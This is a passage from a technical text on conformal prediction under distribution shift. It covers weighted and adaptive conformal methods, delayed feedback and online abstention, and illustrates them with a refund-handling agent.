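1. On labelled runs of the original agent, train a scorer that uses hidden states, statistics about the run and the agreement among the five answers. Fit a curve that converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Collect unlabelled runs from the trained agent. Rank them by how well the sampled answers agree with each other and with those of the original model.
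3. Learn a small adjustment that moves the scores towards this ranking, with a penalty for moving them far.
4. Convert the adjusted scores into probabilities with the old curve.

On four sets of questions, the average AUROC was 0.721, compared with about 0.65 for the best of the other estimators. Most of this advantage comes from the scorer, which reached 0.704 without the test-time adjustment. The adjustment helped most on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, where it raised the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.672. It slightly worsened the average ECE, from 0.065 to 0.069.

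The adjustment needs a reasonable number of runs. With two unlabelled questions, it lowered the average AUROC to 0.631, but with 64 it achieved most of the improvement. Sampling the extra answers increased the number of tokens by only 0.8%.

Because the adjustment uses only a ranking, it can't correct for a change in the agent's overall success rate. If training raises the refund agent's success rate from 60% to 75% but leaves the ranking of requests unchanged, the old curve will still produce forecasts that average around 60%. Correcting them requires some labelled outcomes from the new agent, or another way to estimate its success rate.

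## Reweighting past cases to match new inputs

Requests arrive all day, but staff have to decide each one before anyone knows the right answer, so labelled outcomes come slowly. If only the mix of requests has changed (covariate shift), the shop can correct its conformal threshold without waiting for new labels. It uses the unlabelled requests to reweight its logged cases, counting those that resemble current requests more heavily and the others less.

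### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reweight past cases without losing the coverage guarantee. Let the weight w(x) be the probability of request x in deployment divided by its probability in the log. A weight of 3 means such requests are three times as common in deployment as in the log.

1. Compute the calibration scores as before, and give each score the weight of its request.
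2. Add one more entry, with a score of infinity and the weight of the new request. It stands in for the new request's own score, which nobody knows yet.
3. Divide every weight by the total.
4. Go up the sorted scores until they hold at least 1 − α of the weight. The score reached there, called the weighted quantile, is the threshold.
5. Keep every decision whose score is at or below the threshold.

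If every weight is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose electronics grows from 20% of the shop's requests to 60%. Each logged electronics request gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each clothing request gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Of the 99 calibration cases, 79 are about clothing and 20 about electronics. The old threshold was the 90th score, 0.70. When a new electronics request arrives, the total weight is 79 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 + 3 = 102.5.

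| Score | Calibration cases | Weight added | Share of total weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or less | 76 clothing, 14 electronics | 80 | 78.0% |
| 0.74 | Electronics | 3 | 81.0% |
| 0.77 | Clothing | 0.5 | 81.5% |
| 0.80 | Electronics | 3 | 84.4% |
| 0.83 | Electronics | 3 | 87.3% |
| 0.86 | Electronics | 3 | 90.2% |

The share passes 90% at 0.86, so the agent now keeps every decision with a probability of at least 0.14 instead of 0.30. If the model gives 0.60 to a full refund, 0.22 to a partial refund, 0.10 to store credit and 0.08 to refusal, the old set contains only the full refund, and the new set also contains the partial refund. For a new clothing request, the total weight is 100 instead of 102.5, but the threshold is the same.

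If the weights are exact and the correct decision for a given request hasn't changed, the set contains that decision with probability at least 1 − α on the new mix. This probability is an average across requests, so coverage can still be lower for electronics than for clothing. When a few known groups explain the whole change, as they do here, a separate threshold for each group is simpler. The electronics threshold would be the 19th of its 20 scores, 0.91, and its guarantee would hold for any mix of the two groups. Weights are more useful when the change involves many features of a request.

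### Why the weights restore the guarantee

Suppose one logged request and one new request are shuffled together, and one is for clothing and the other for electronics. The relative probability that the new request is the electronics one is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the relative probability that it is the clothing one is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The odds are 6 to 1 in favor of electronics, the same as the ratio of the weights, which are 3 for electronics and 0.5 for clothing.

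Likewise, among 100 shuffled requests, request i is the new one with probability w(x_i) divided by the sum of all 100 weights. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted list, and it falls at or below the list's weighted 90% point with probability at least 90%. Replacing the unknown score with infinity can't lower that point.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. Cases have this property if their joint probability can be written as a product of one weight factor for each case and a function that does not depend on the order of the cases. Independent cases have it even if they come from different distributions, as long as anything that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in the log. The weights only have to be right up to a common factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by the total.

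Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with only five input features. They used 5,000 random splits and a deliberately skewed test set. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the skewed test points on average, and exact weights raised this to 90.8%. In *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), weighting also restored average coverage in simulations with 5 to 20 features.

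### When the set contains every answer

Suppose a recall raises requests about one heater from 0.1% of the total to 1.2%. Each heater request then gets a weight of 12, while other requests keep a weight of about 1. If none of the 99 calibration cases is about the heater, a new heater request puts 12/(99 + 12) = 10.8% of the weight at infinity. The calibration scores have the other 89.2%, which is less than the required 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains all four decisions.

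In general this happens when the new request's weight exceeds α/(1 − α) times the total weight of the calibration cases. For 99 cases of weight 1 and α = 0.1, the limit is 11. With 999 such cases the limit is 111, and a heater request would put only 1.2% of the weight at infinity.

Such sets count as successes in the coverage figures, so the shop should also record how often they occur.

### Effective sample size

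Unequal weights make the threshold less stable because fewer cases determine it. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², computed over the calibration cases. In the electronics example it is 99.5²/(79 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50, so the 99 weighted cases give a threshold about as stable as 50 equally weighted ones would. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets would rise from about 3 percentage points to about 4.

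Coverage in the wing-noise experiment also varied more between splits with weighting than without. Tibshirani and colleagues tested why by running the unweighted method on unskewed test data, with the number of calibration points cut to the weighted method's effective sample size. Coverage then varied nearly as much as it had with weighting, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

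The guarantee averages over these good and bad calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that even without a shift, a large calibration set gives coverage below the target about half the time. It also proves that part of the extra uncertainty under covariate shift comes from the shift itself, so a better algorithm can't remove it. A shop that wants a high probability of getting at least 90% coverage from its own calibration set has to aim for more than 90%.

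### Estimating the weights

The shop rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them by training a classifier to tell logged requests from new ones. If the classifier gives a request probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). For example, if 200 of 1,000 logged requests and 600 of 1,000 new ones are about electronics, an electronics request drawn from all 2,000 is new with probability 600/800 = 0.75, so its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The other requests are about clothing, and each is new with probability 400/1,200, so its weight is 0.5.

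Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that the weights depend on the classifier's own calibration. The problem is worst when the classifier's probability p is near 1, where a change from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the weight from 19 to 99. In the wing-noise experiment, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Average coverage was then 91.0%, the same as with logistic regression, although some of the random forest's prediction intervals were much longer.

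Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, show how errors in the weights affect coverage. If the shop estimates the weights on data separate from the calibration set, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where ŵ is the estimated weight and the average is over requests like those in the log. Suppose the shop believes electronics has reached 50% of requests when the true figure is 60%. It uses weights of 2.5 and 0.625 instead of 3 and 0.5. Half the average error is ½(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.10, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. This is a worst case. If coverage is 95% for clothing and 70% for electronics, misjudging the mix by 10 points changes overall coverage by only 2.5 points.

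The shop can't compute the average error because it doesn't know the true weights, but it can check whether the weighted log matches the new requests on features such as order value or message length, as it should if the weights are right. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) turns this check into a formal test on incoming inputs, which proposed weights have to pass before anyone uses them to set a threshold. Passing the test doesn't show that the correct decisions have stayed the same.

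### Limiting very large weights

Even exact weights can do more harm than the shift they correct. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) describes a small shift concentrated on a tiny region of inputs. For example, suppose a kind of request made up one in 100,000 logged cases, and its share then rises by one percentage point. Ignoring this shift lowers coverage by at most one percentage point, but correcting for it gives each such request a weight of about 1,000. If one of them is among 1,000 calibration cases, it carries about half the total weight and largely determines the threshold for all inputs.

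Wang and Goel limit the weights to a maximum B while estimating them, then raise the coverage target to compensate. The weight lost to the limit is 1 minus the average limited weight over the log, which the shop can estimate from data. With B = 10 in this example, the loss is about 0.01, and a target of 91% makes up for it. Limiting works less well when large weights are common. If the shop limited the electronics weight to 2, it would lose 0.2 of the total and need an impossible target of 110% to compensate.

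Laghuvarapu and colleagues use kernel mean matching instead of a classifier. It chooses weights, capped in size, that make the logged inputs resemble the new ones on average, as measured by a similarity function. They bound the coverage error by one term for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. With an effective sample of 50, the second term alone is 0.88 at 95% confidence, so the bound is useful for comparing sets of weights but not for predicting the shop's coverage. A selective version also drops new inputs that resemble nothing in the log, which the shop would send to staff, and its guarantee applies only to the rest. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method cut the gap between target and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches.

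### When the frequencies of the answers change

Under label shift, a past case's weight depends on its correct answer instead of its input. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sets the weight to the answer's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the log. If refusals rise from 20% of correct decisions to 50%, each logged case where refusal was correct has a weight of 2.5 and every other case has a weight of 0.625. Because the correct answer to a new request is unknown, the method tries each possible answer and assigns that answer's weight to a score of infinity, so each answer has its own threshold.

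The shop can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions. Suppose that in the log the model predicted refusal for 80% of requests that deserved it and 10% of the others. If it now predicts refusal for 45% of requests, the share q that deserve refusal satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, which gives q = 0.5. The coverage guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases if the weights are exact, but Podkopaev and Ramdas prove it for estimated weights only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and under an extra technical condition. On a wine-quality dataset with shifted frequencies, coverage was close to the target with exact weights, slightly lower with estimated weights and much lower with no correction.

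### Reweighting language-model prompts

A prompt has too many possible wordings for the shop to estimate how common each one is. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore use a method called DS-CP, which estimates the weights from embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

1. Convert the logged prompts and a batch of unlabelled new prompts into embeddings.
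2. Train a classifier to separate the two groups, and use its probabilities to compute a weight for each calibration case.
3. At infinity, put the largest calibration weight, λ, instead of the new prompt's own weight.
4. Take the weighted quantile, and use it as the threshold for the whole batch.

For the refund agent, the prompt should be the customer's first message. The later steps depend on the agent's policy, so their weights would too.

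The third step reduces the effect of unusual prompts. Without it, a classifier can often separate the groups almost perfectly, because an embedding has several hundred numbers, so new prompts get enormous weights and their sets contain every answer. In the heater example, DS-CP would use a weight of 1 instead of 12 at infinity. The threshold would then be the ordinary 90th score, and the heater request would get a set of normal size.

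Even with damping, prediction sets can contain every possible answer. Lin, Li and colleagues prove that the share of weight at infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. At α = 0.1, every set therefore contains every possible answer if n_eff is below 9, and this can't happen if n_eff is 81 or more.

Lin, Li and colleagues tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects, using 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target coverage of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of the target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. DS-CP raised every model's median coverage and left fewer pairs below 90%, with modestly larger prediction sets. Results were similar with three embedding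 models, three classifiers and a second conformal score. Setting λ below the largest weight risked too little coverage, while setting it above that weight mostly made the sets larger.

Coverage rose most where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest short. Enlarging every prediction set would produce much the same pattern, because coverage of 70% has more room to rise than coverage of 95%. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that DS-CP responds to the shift, which is how Lin, Li and colleagues interpret it. Their experiments compared DS-CP only with ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% coverage target. A better comparison would raise that target until the ordinary method's sets had the same average size as DS-CP's.

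Damping also weakens the guarantee. Even with exact weights and a pure covariate shift, the proven coverage is 1 − α minus a loss that depends on how much the scores differ between logged and new prompts. The loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted cases lie close to the new prompt. If the prompts haven't shifted and all the weights are 1, the loss is zero and DS-CP is the same as split conformal prediction. Damping should matter little when the effective sample is large and no single request has much weight. For requests like the heater ones, it replaces an uninformative but safe set with one that may miss the answer.

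### Fixed weights and the bound of Barber and colleagues

The guarantee for DS-CP extends a result by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. They let the user choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, without looking at the data, and give the new case a weight of 1. A shop that worries about drift would give recent cases the most weight. For any joint distribution of the cases, coverage is at least

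1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i,

where w̃_i is the weight of case i divided by the total, including the new case's weight of 1. The distance d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole list of scores changes when case i and the new case swap places. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem under the condition that no calibration case weighs more than the new one, so DS-CP sets λ to the largest weight. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. Estimated density ratios lack this protection, because a classifier that wrongly detects a shift can produce weights that lower coverage that was fine before.

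The bound covers changes in the correct decisions as well as in the mix of requests. Suppose a new refund policy took effect k labelled requests ago, and each case has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it. If the cases are independent, the loss is at most 0.99^k, or 37% after 100 requests and 5% after 300. Faster decay reduces the weight of cases from the old policy sooner but leaves fewer effective cases. At α = 0.1, any decay factor of 0.9 or less puts more than 10% of the weight at infinity, so every set contains all four decisions.

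Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 3,444 measurements of Australian electricity transfers, using a version that refits the model for each new case. Weights that decayed by a factor of 0.99 raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and made the prediction intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, coverage was about 90% with or without weights.

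The shop can rarely compute the loss in the bound. The distances depend on the new request's score for its correct decision, which the shop doesn't have, and on entire distributions, from each of which it may have seen only one case. The shop can bound the distances using the requests instead of the scores, but the result can be very loose. For independent cases, d_i is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two cases. When electronics grows from 20% to 60% of requests, d is 0.4, so the bound with equal weights allows a loss of 63 percentage points, while the actual loss in that example was 10 points. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge, such as that drift is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. They leave open whether one can tell from the data when the loss is small.

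### Where reweighting fails

If the shop starts selling phone contracts, the log contains nothing like the new requests. Their true weight is infinite, so the correct output is a set with all four decisions. But an estimated weight is usually finite. With the classifier's probabilities capped at 0.99, a phone request gets a weight of at most 99. Against 999 calibration cases of weight 1, that puts only 9% of the weight at infinity, so the shop gets an ordinary-looking threshold based entirely on other products. The shop can't detect this from the effective sample size, which is still 999, so it also has to check the weights of the new requests.

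The correct decisions can change while the inputs stay the same. When the return window shrinks from 30 days to 14, the classifier finds no difference between old and new requests, so all the weights are 1 and the threshold doesn't change. If 15% of requests fall between the two limits and coverage for them drops from 90% to 20%, overall coverage falls to 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79.5%. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) bounds the actual error rate using both the error in the weights and the change in how the correct decisions depend on the inputs, so better weights alone can't make the bound tight.

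Changing the serving settings also leaves all the weights at 1, because the requests stay the same and only the model's scores change. Reweighting therefore can't prevent the kind of drop in coverage that Doula and Mühlhäuser measured on MMLU-Pro.

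## Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Reweighting can't correct for a shorter return window or a new serving temperature, but both changes can cause more misses. The shop sees these misses once staff know the correct decisions. It can then raise the conformal threshold after a miss and lower it after a success, even if it doesn't know what changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a rule with a single moving number. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps the split conformal recipe but replaces the fixed error rate α with a working error rate α_t. Let err_t be 1 if the set for request t omitted the correct decision and 0 if it contained it. After each outcome,

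α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where the step size γ controls how fast the rule reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. A lower α_t means a higher threshold and larger sets.

Of the 99 calibration scores from before, the 90th is 0.70 and the next three are 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80. The threshold for each request is the ⌈100(1 − α_t)⌉-th score.

| Request | α_t | Position | Threshold | Score of the correct decision | Result | Next α_t |
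|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | 0.70 | 0.40 | Success | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 90th | 0.70 | 0.82 | Miss | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 91st | 0.74 | 0.79 | Miss | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 92nd | 0.77 | 0.55 | Success | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 92nd | 0.77 | 0.85 | Miss | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.075 | 93rd | 0.80 | 0.78 | Success | 0.076 |

The original threshold of 0.70 would have missed the correct decision on request 6 as well.

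### Why the average error rate approaches the target

Adding up the updates over T requests gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).

In the table, this is 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.6 − 3) = 0.076. Rearranged, it becomes

(misses / T) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The gap between the observed error rate and the target therefore depends only on how far α_t has moved, and α_t can't move far. If it drops below 0, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every decision, so the next outcome is a success and α_t rises. Since one update changes α_t by less than γ, it never falls below −γ. In the same way, an α_t above 1 gives an empty set and a certain miss, so α_t never exceeds 1 + γ. The gap is therefore at most

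(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

in either direction. The proof assumes nothing about the requests, the policy or the model, and it allows the shop to change the scores or the calibration set along the way.

With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.091 after 1,000 outcomes. After 50 outcomes it is 1.82, which is useless because it exceeds 1. Most of the bound allows for too few misses, since the number of misses can be as many as 91 below 10% of requests. It can be at most 11 above 10%, which agrees with Fang's version of the bound.

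Even the limit of 11 extra misses is nearly useless for a single trajectory, because it allows 2 + 11 = 13 wrong steps in a 20-step task. The agent also rarely learns whether a step was right while the task is still running, so the shop has to count whole requests instead of steps.

### What the bound permits

Misses can still come in clusters. After 200 successes in a row on easy requests, α_t has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. If the requests then become harder, the agent could miss 34 times in a row before ACI is certain to return a set containing every possible decision.

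A large step size tightens the bound but makes the sets less useful. With γ = 1, the number of misses can exceed 10% of requests by only about one. But the first miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to −0.8, so the next nine sets contain all four decisions regardless of what the customers wrote.

The uninformative rule described earlier, which returns all four decisions on nine of every ten requests and none on the tenth, also satisfies the bound. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* therefore uses a stricter measure. For each request, it takes the probability, given everything seen so far, that the set contains the correct answer, and measures how far that probability is from the target of 0.9. The regret is the sum of these distances. The uninformative rule is off by 0.1 on nine requests and by 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18 per request, so its regret grows in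 proportion to T.

Gibbs and Candès also bound ACI's typical error at a single moment, but only for fixed scores and an environment that switches randomly between hidden states with constant probabilities. This bound is loose. If the α_t the shop needs changes by 0.0001 per request on average, the bound allows the miss probability to be off by about 12 percentage points (root mean square), even with ideal scores and the best step size, about 0.014.

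The bound also doesn't limit the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* studies intervals for numerical outcomes that may arrive in any pattern. Any method that keeps its intervals close in size to the best fixed interval must make several times the allowed number of errors on some sequences. The paper also proves that a method that guarantees such intervals for every sequence, however conditions change, makes too many errors even on some sequences where conditions are stable.

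### Tests of ACI

In practice, ACI does better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90% on all 12, while a fixed threshold failed clearly on at least four, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. ACI's coverage stayed near the target, while the fixed threshold lost coverage whenever the time zone changed.

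The choice of score also affected ACI's coverage, which varied much more when Gibbs and Candès scored the volatility forecasts by their raw error instead of the error relative to the predicted volatility, because raw errors grow in turbulent markets. The refund shop therefore has reason to choose a score whose typical size is similar for clothing and electronics.

*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on the cost and carbon use of AI agents, tested ACI on agent conversations. It set a conformal bound on short-context conversations and applied it to long-context ones. The fixed bound covered 98.8% of cases against a target of 90%, so it was too cautious and would have rejected work needlessly. ACI with γ = 0.02 brought coverage to 90.0%. The test doesn't show how many errors ACI would let through while recovering from a shift that made the bound too loose.

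### Tuning the step size

Suppose a shift has doubled the miss rate to 20%, and lowering α_t steadily from 0.10 to 0.05 would bring it back to 10%. On average, the excess over 10% halves about every 35 requests with γ = 0.01 and about every 350 with γ = 0.001. With γ = 0.1 it halves about every three requests, but a single miss at α_t = 0.10 moves the threshold from the 90th score to the 99th. The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the shop doesn't know.

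*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces DtACI, a method that avoids choosing a single step size by running several copies of ACI at once.

1. Give each copy its own step size. The experiments use eight, from 0.001 to 0.128.
2. When an outcome arrives, find β_t, the largest working error rate whose set would still have contained the correct answer.
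3. Give each copy a loss based on its distance from β_t. Multiply the distance by 0.1 if the copy's set was larger than necessary and by 0.9 if it missed the answer.
4. Multiply each copy's weight by exp(−η × loss), then share a small part of the total weight equally among all copies.
5. Use the weighted average of the copies' α_t for the next request.

For example, suppose β_t is 0.05. A copy at 0.10 misses the answer and has a loss of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A copy at 0.04 includes it and has a loss of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. With the suggested η, about 2.8 for eight copies, the first copy loses 12% of its weight and the second loses 0.3%. The shared weight in step 4 lets a copy that did badly last month recover quickly when conditions suit it again.

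DtACI's average loss over any stretch of requests is close to that of the best moving target, and the difference shrinks as the stretch gets longer and conditions change less. However, Gibbs and Candès prove that DtACI keeps ACI's exact long-run average only if η and the shared weight shrink to zero, and they advise against shrinking them unless the rate of change is steady. In their examples, the bias from not shrinking them was too small to matter.

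AgACI, an earlier method, also tunes the step size but gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones. In simulations with smooth drift, DtACI and AgACI performed nearly identically. When small jumps gave way to large ones and then to small ones again, AgACI was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it, while DtACI adjusted both times. With no drift, DtACI did slightly worse than AgACI because its step size can't reach zero.

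Gibbs and Candès also used the simulations to address an objection from Bastani and colleagues that ACI might reach its average coverage by swinging between sets that are too small and too large. The true best α_t is known in a simulation, so they could check that DtACI's α_t followed it closely.

### Recomputing old scores

ACI and DtACI change which position in the list of scores sets the threshold, but they don't change the scores. If older versions of the model produced some of those scores, the list includes errors that the current model would no longer make. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) introduces RetroAdj, which recomputes the whole list after every outcome. It refits the prediction model on the most recent cases and calculates the error the model would have made on each case if that case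 had been left out of the fit. ACI or DtACI then sets α_t as usual.

Refitting the model once per case would be far too slow, so RetroAdj needs a model whose left-out errors can be computed without refitting. For linear smoothers, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, the left-out error equals the ordinary error divided by 1 − S, where S is the weight of a case's own outcome in its prediction. If the fitted model misses a case by 0.6 and S is 0.25, the left-out error is 0.8. With further shortcuts, the computation per outcome grows with the square of the number of cases instead of the fourth power.

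In two simulations with one abrupt change, Jun and Ohn ran ACI on kernel ridge regression models with and without the adjustment. The adjustment lowered coverage from 95.5% and 93.7% to 90.5% and 90.3%, close to the 90% target, and made the intervals 30% and 19% narrower. Without it, large errors from just after the change probably stayed in the list and kept the intervals wide. The adjusted method also kept its coverage steadier than the others on crime statistics, electricity prices and a stock that collapsed in 2008.

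All these experiments involve predicting a single number. The method depends on how many recent cases it keeps, and every experiment kept 250. Language models lack the refitting shortcut that RetroAdj uses, so the shop can't apply it to the refund agent. It could apply it to a small separate model, such as one that predicts the cost of handling a return.

### Restarting when drift appears

A third way to adapt faster is to discard old scores once they stop fitting new data. DriftOCP, the method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, does this in rounds.

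1. Divide the requests into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Take the threshold for each round from the scores of the round before.
2. After each outcome, look at every stretch of requests that ends now and began within the current round. Count the successes in it, subtract 90% of its length, and divide the size of the difference by the square root of the length.
3. If any result exceeds a limit, start again with a round of 3. Otherwise continue.

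Checking every starting point matters because a bad stretch that follows a good one can cancel out in the total.

For N abrupt changes in T requests, the regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 requests and three changes, this expression equals 200, which is an average distance from the target of 2 percentage points. The bound leaves out constants that can be large. For gradual drift, the bound is √T + V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the total movement of the score distribution. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on either rate. The proof requires independent cases, scores fixed before deployment and an outcome after every request. In the refund shop, cases are not independent if one customer sends several related requests.

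The simulations support the idea, but they use a much lower limit than the theorem does. The theorem uses a limit of at least 24√(log 4), or about 28, which the agent would exceed only after missing almost 1,000 requests in a row. The experiments use a limit of 4, which the agent would exceed after 20 misses in a row. Even this limit is slow to catch moderate changes. If the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected value of the test reaches 4 only after 1,600 requests, unless a new round replaces the threshold first.

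Over 10,000 simulated cases with sudden, gradual or no changes, DriftOCP's regret was close to that of ACI with the best step size for each setting, which nobody could have known in advance. The simulations used only simple regression problems.

### When outcomes arrive late

The refund shop may not know the correct decision until an appeal or an audit weeks later. Gibbs and Candès listed delayed outcomes as an open problem for ACI in 2021. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses the case where every outcome arrives τ requests late and updates the α used τ requests earlier. This splits the process into τ separate copies of ACI. With a delay of 50 requests, each copy gets only 20 of the first 1,000 outcomes. The bound on the gap becomes 0.91/(0.01 × 20) = 4.55, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

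Keeping one threshold and updating it whenever an outcome arrives costs much less. For this version, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give the bound

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T,

where the scores lie between 0 and B, η is the step size for the threshold itself, and d is the longest delay. With B = 1, η = 0.01 and 1,000 requests, a delay of up to 50 raises the bound from 0.101 to 0.151. The delay adds to the error instead of multiplying it. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates in the same way and finds that a delay of up to D rounds multiplies only the small step-size terms in its bound by D.

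*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes, however, that a single threshold can overshoot. Suppose the shop's α_t has just reached the right value, but 40 outcomes from the old threshold, which missed 20% of the time, have yet to arrive. Their 8 misses and 32 successes will lower α_t by another 0.04. To limit such swings on a stream of consumer complaints, the paper scales each update by the share of the day's outcomes it contains, so that a day's complaints add up to one full step.

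Whether a delay does harm also depends on how long conditions last. If audits take two weeks, ACI can follow a change that lasts a year. But it will receive the misses from a four-day holiday rush after the rush ends, and will then enlarge the sets for ordinary requests. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio predicted interval quality well when errors faded gradually, and less well when volatility or hidden regimes changed.

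Delays can also depend on the outcome. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund complains the same day, while a refund granted wrongly goes unnoticed until an audit. Wang and Simeone's long-run bound holds for any pattern of delays up to d. Guarantees that rely on probability are more fragile. For example, the one in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) holds with late labels only if the delays are independent of the outcomes.

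### When some outcomes never arrive

Staff may not have time to follow up every request. Wang and Simeone's method lets the shop track only K open cases at a time. The shop randomly chooses which requests to track and for how long, and weights each outcome it sees by the inverse of its chance of being seen, so an outcome with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The expected gap from the target shrinks as (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), up to a constant. With T = 10,000 requests and delays of up to d = 100, this is 0.1 for one tracked case, 0.022 for five, and 0.01 with no limit, so tracking a few cases at a time works almost as well as tracking them all.

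*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) presents a method that selects when to request an outcome. The method's regret bound grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T typical when every outcome is observed.

Sometimes the outcome is visible only if the agent's set contained it. For example, when a search tool returns a list of documents, the user can point to the right one only if it is on the list. ACI still works in this situation because its update uses only whether the list contained the right document, but DtACI doesn't, because its update also requires how much larger the list should have been. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives a method for this kind of feedback, but assumes independent cases from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*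 (2026) removes that assumption, so its method also applies when the distribution shifts.

### Learning to abstain from a thumbs up or down

Many agents return one answer instead of a set, and the only feedback is whether the user accepts it. When the agent abstains, nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, a method for this case. The agent answers if its confidence reaches a threshold, and ExAUL learns which of 1,000 possible thresholds to use.

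After every question, each threshold gets a loss of 0 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong one, or (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for abstaining, where α is now the target for selective risk and λ = √T. With T = 30,000 questions and α = 0.1, the loss is 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for abstaining, so answering has the lower expected loss if the chance of error is below about 10.6%. This limit is stricter than the 10% target because even the least certain answers have to meet it individually, while the target applies only to the average.

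For each question, ExAUL does the following.

1. Draw a threshold at random, giving more chance to those with more weight.
2. Answer if the confidence reaches it, and record the thumbs up or down. Otherwise abstain.
3. Work out which other thresholds would have led to the same action. They have the same loss.
4. Divide that loss by the total probability of drawing one of these thresholds, plus a small constant.
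5. Lower the weight of each of them according to the result.

The third step, which Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking, makes the method practical. Suppose the confidence is 0.83, the agent draws a threshold of 0.60, and its answer is wrong. Every threshold up to 0.83 would have allowed this answer, so all of them lose weight. If they had 60% of the probability, each loses about 2.5% of its weight. If the agent had drawn 0.90 and abstained, the thresholds above 0.83 would have lost about 0.4%. The random draws sometimes make the agent answer when the best current threshold wouldn't, which is necessary because the method can detect that the agent has become more reliable only when it answers.

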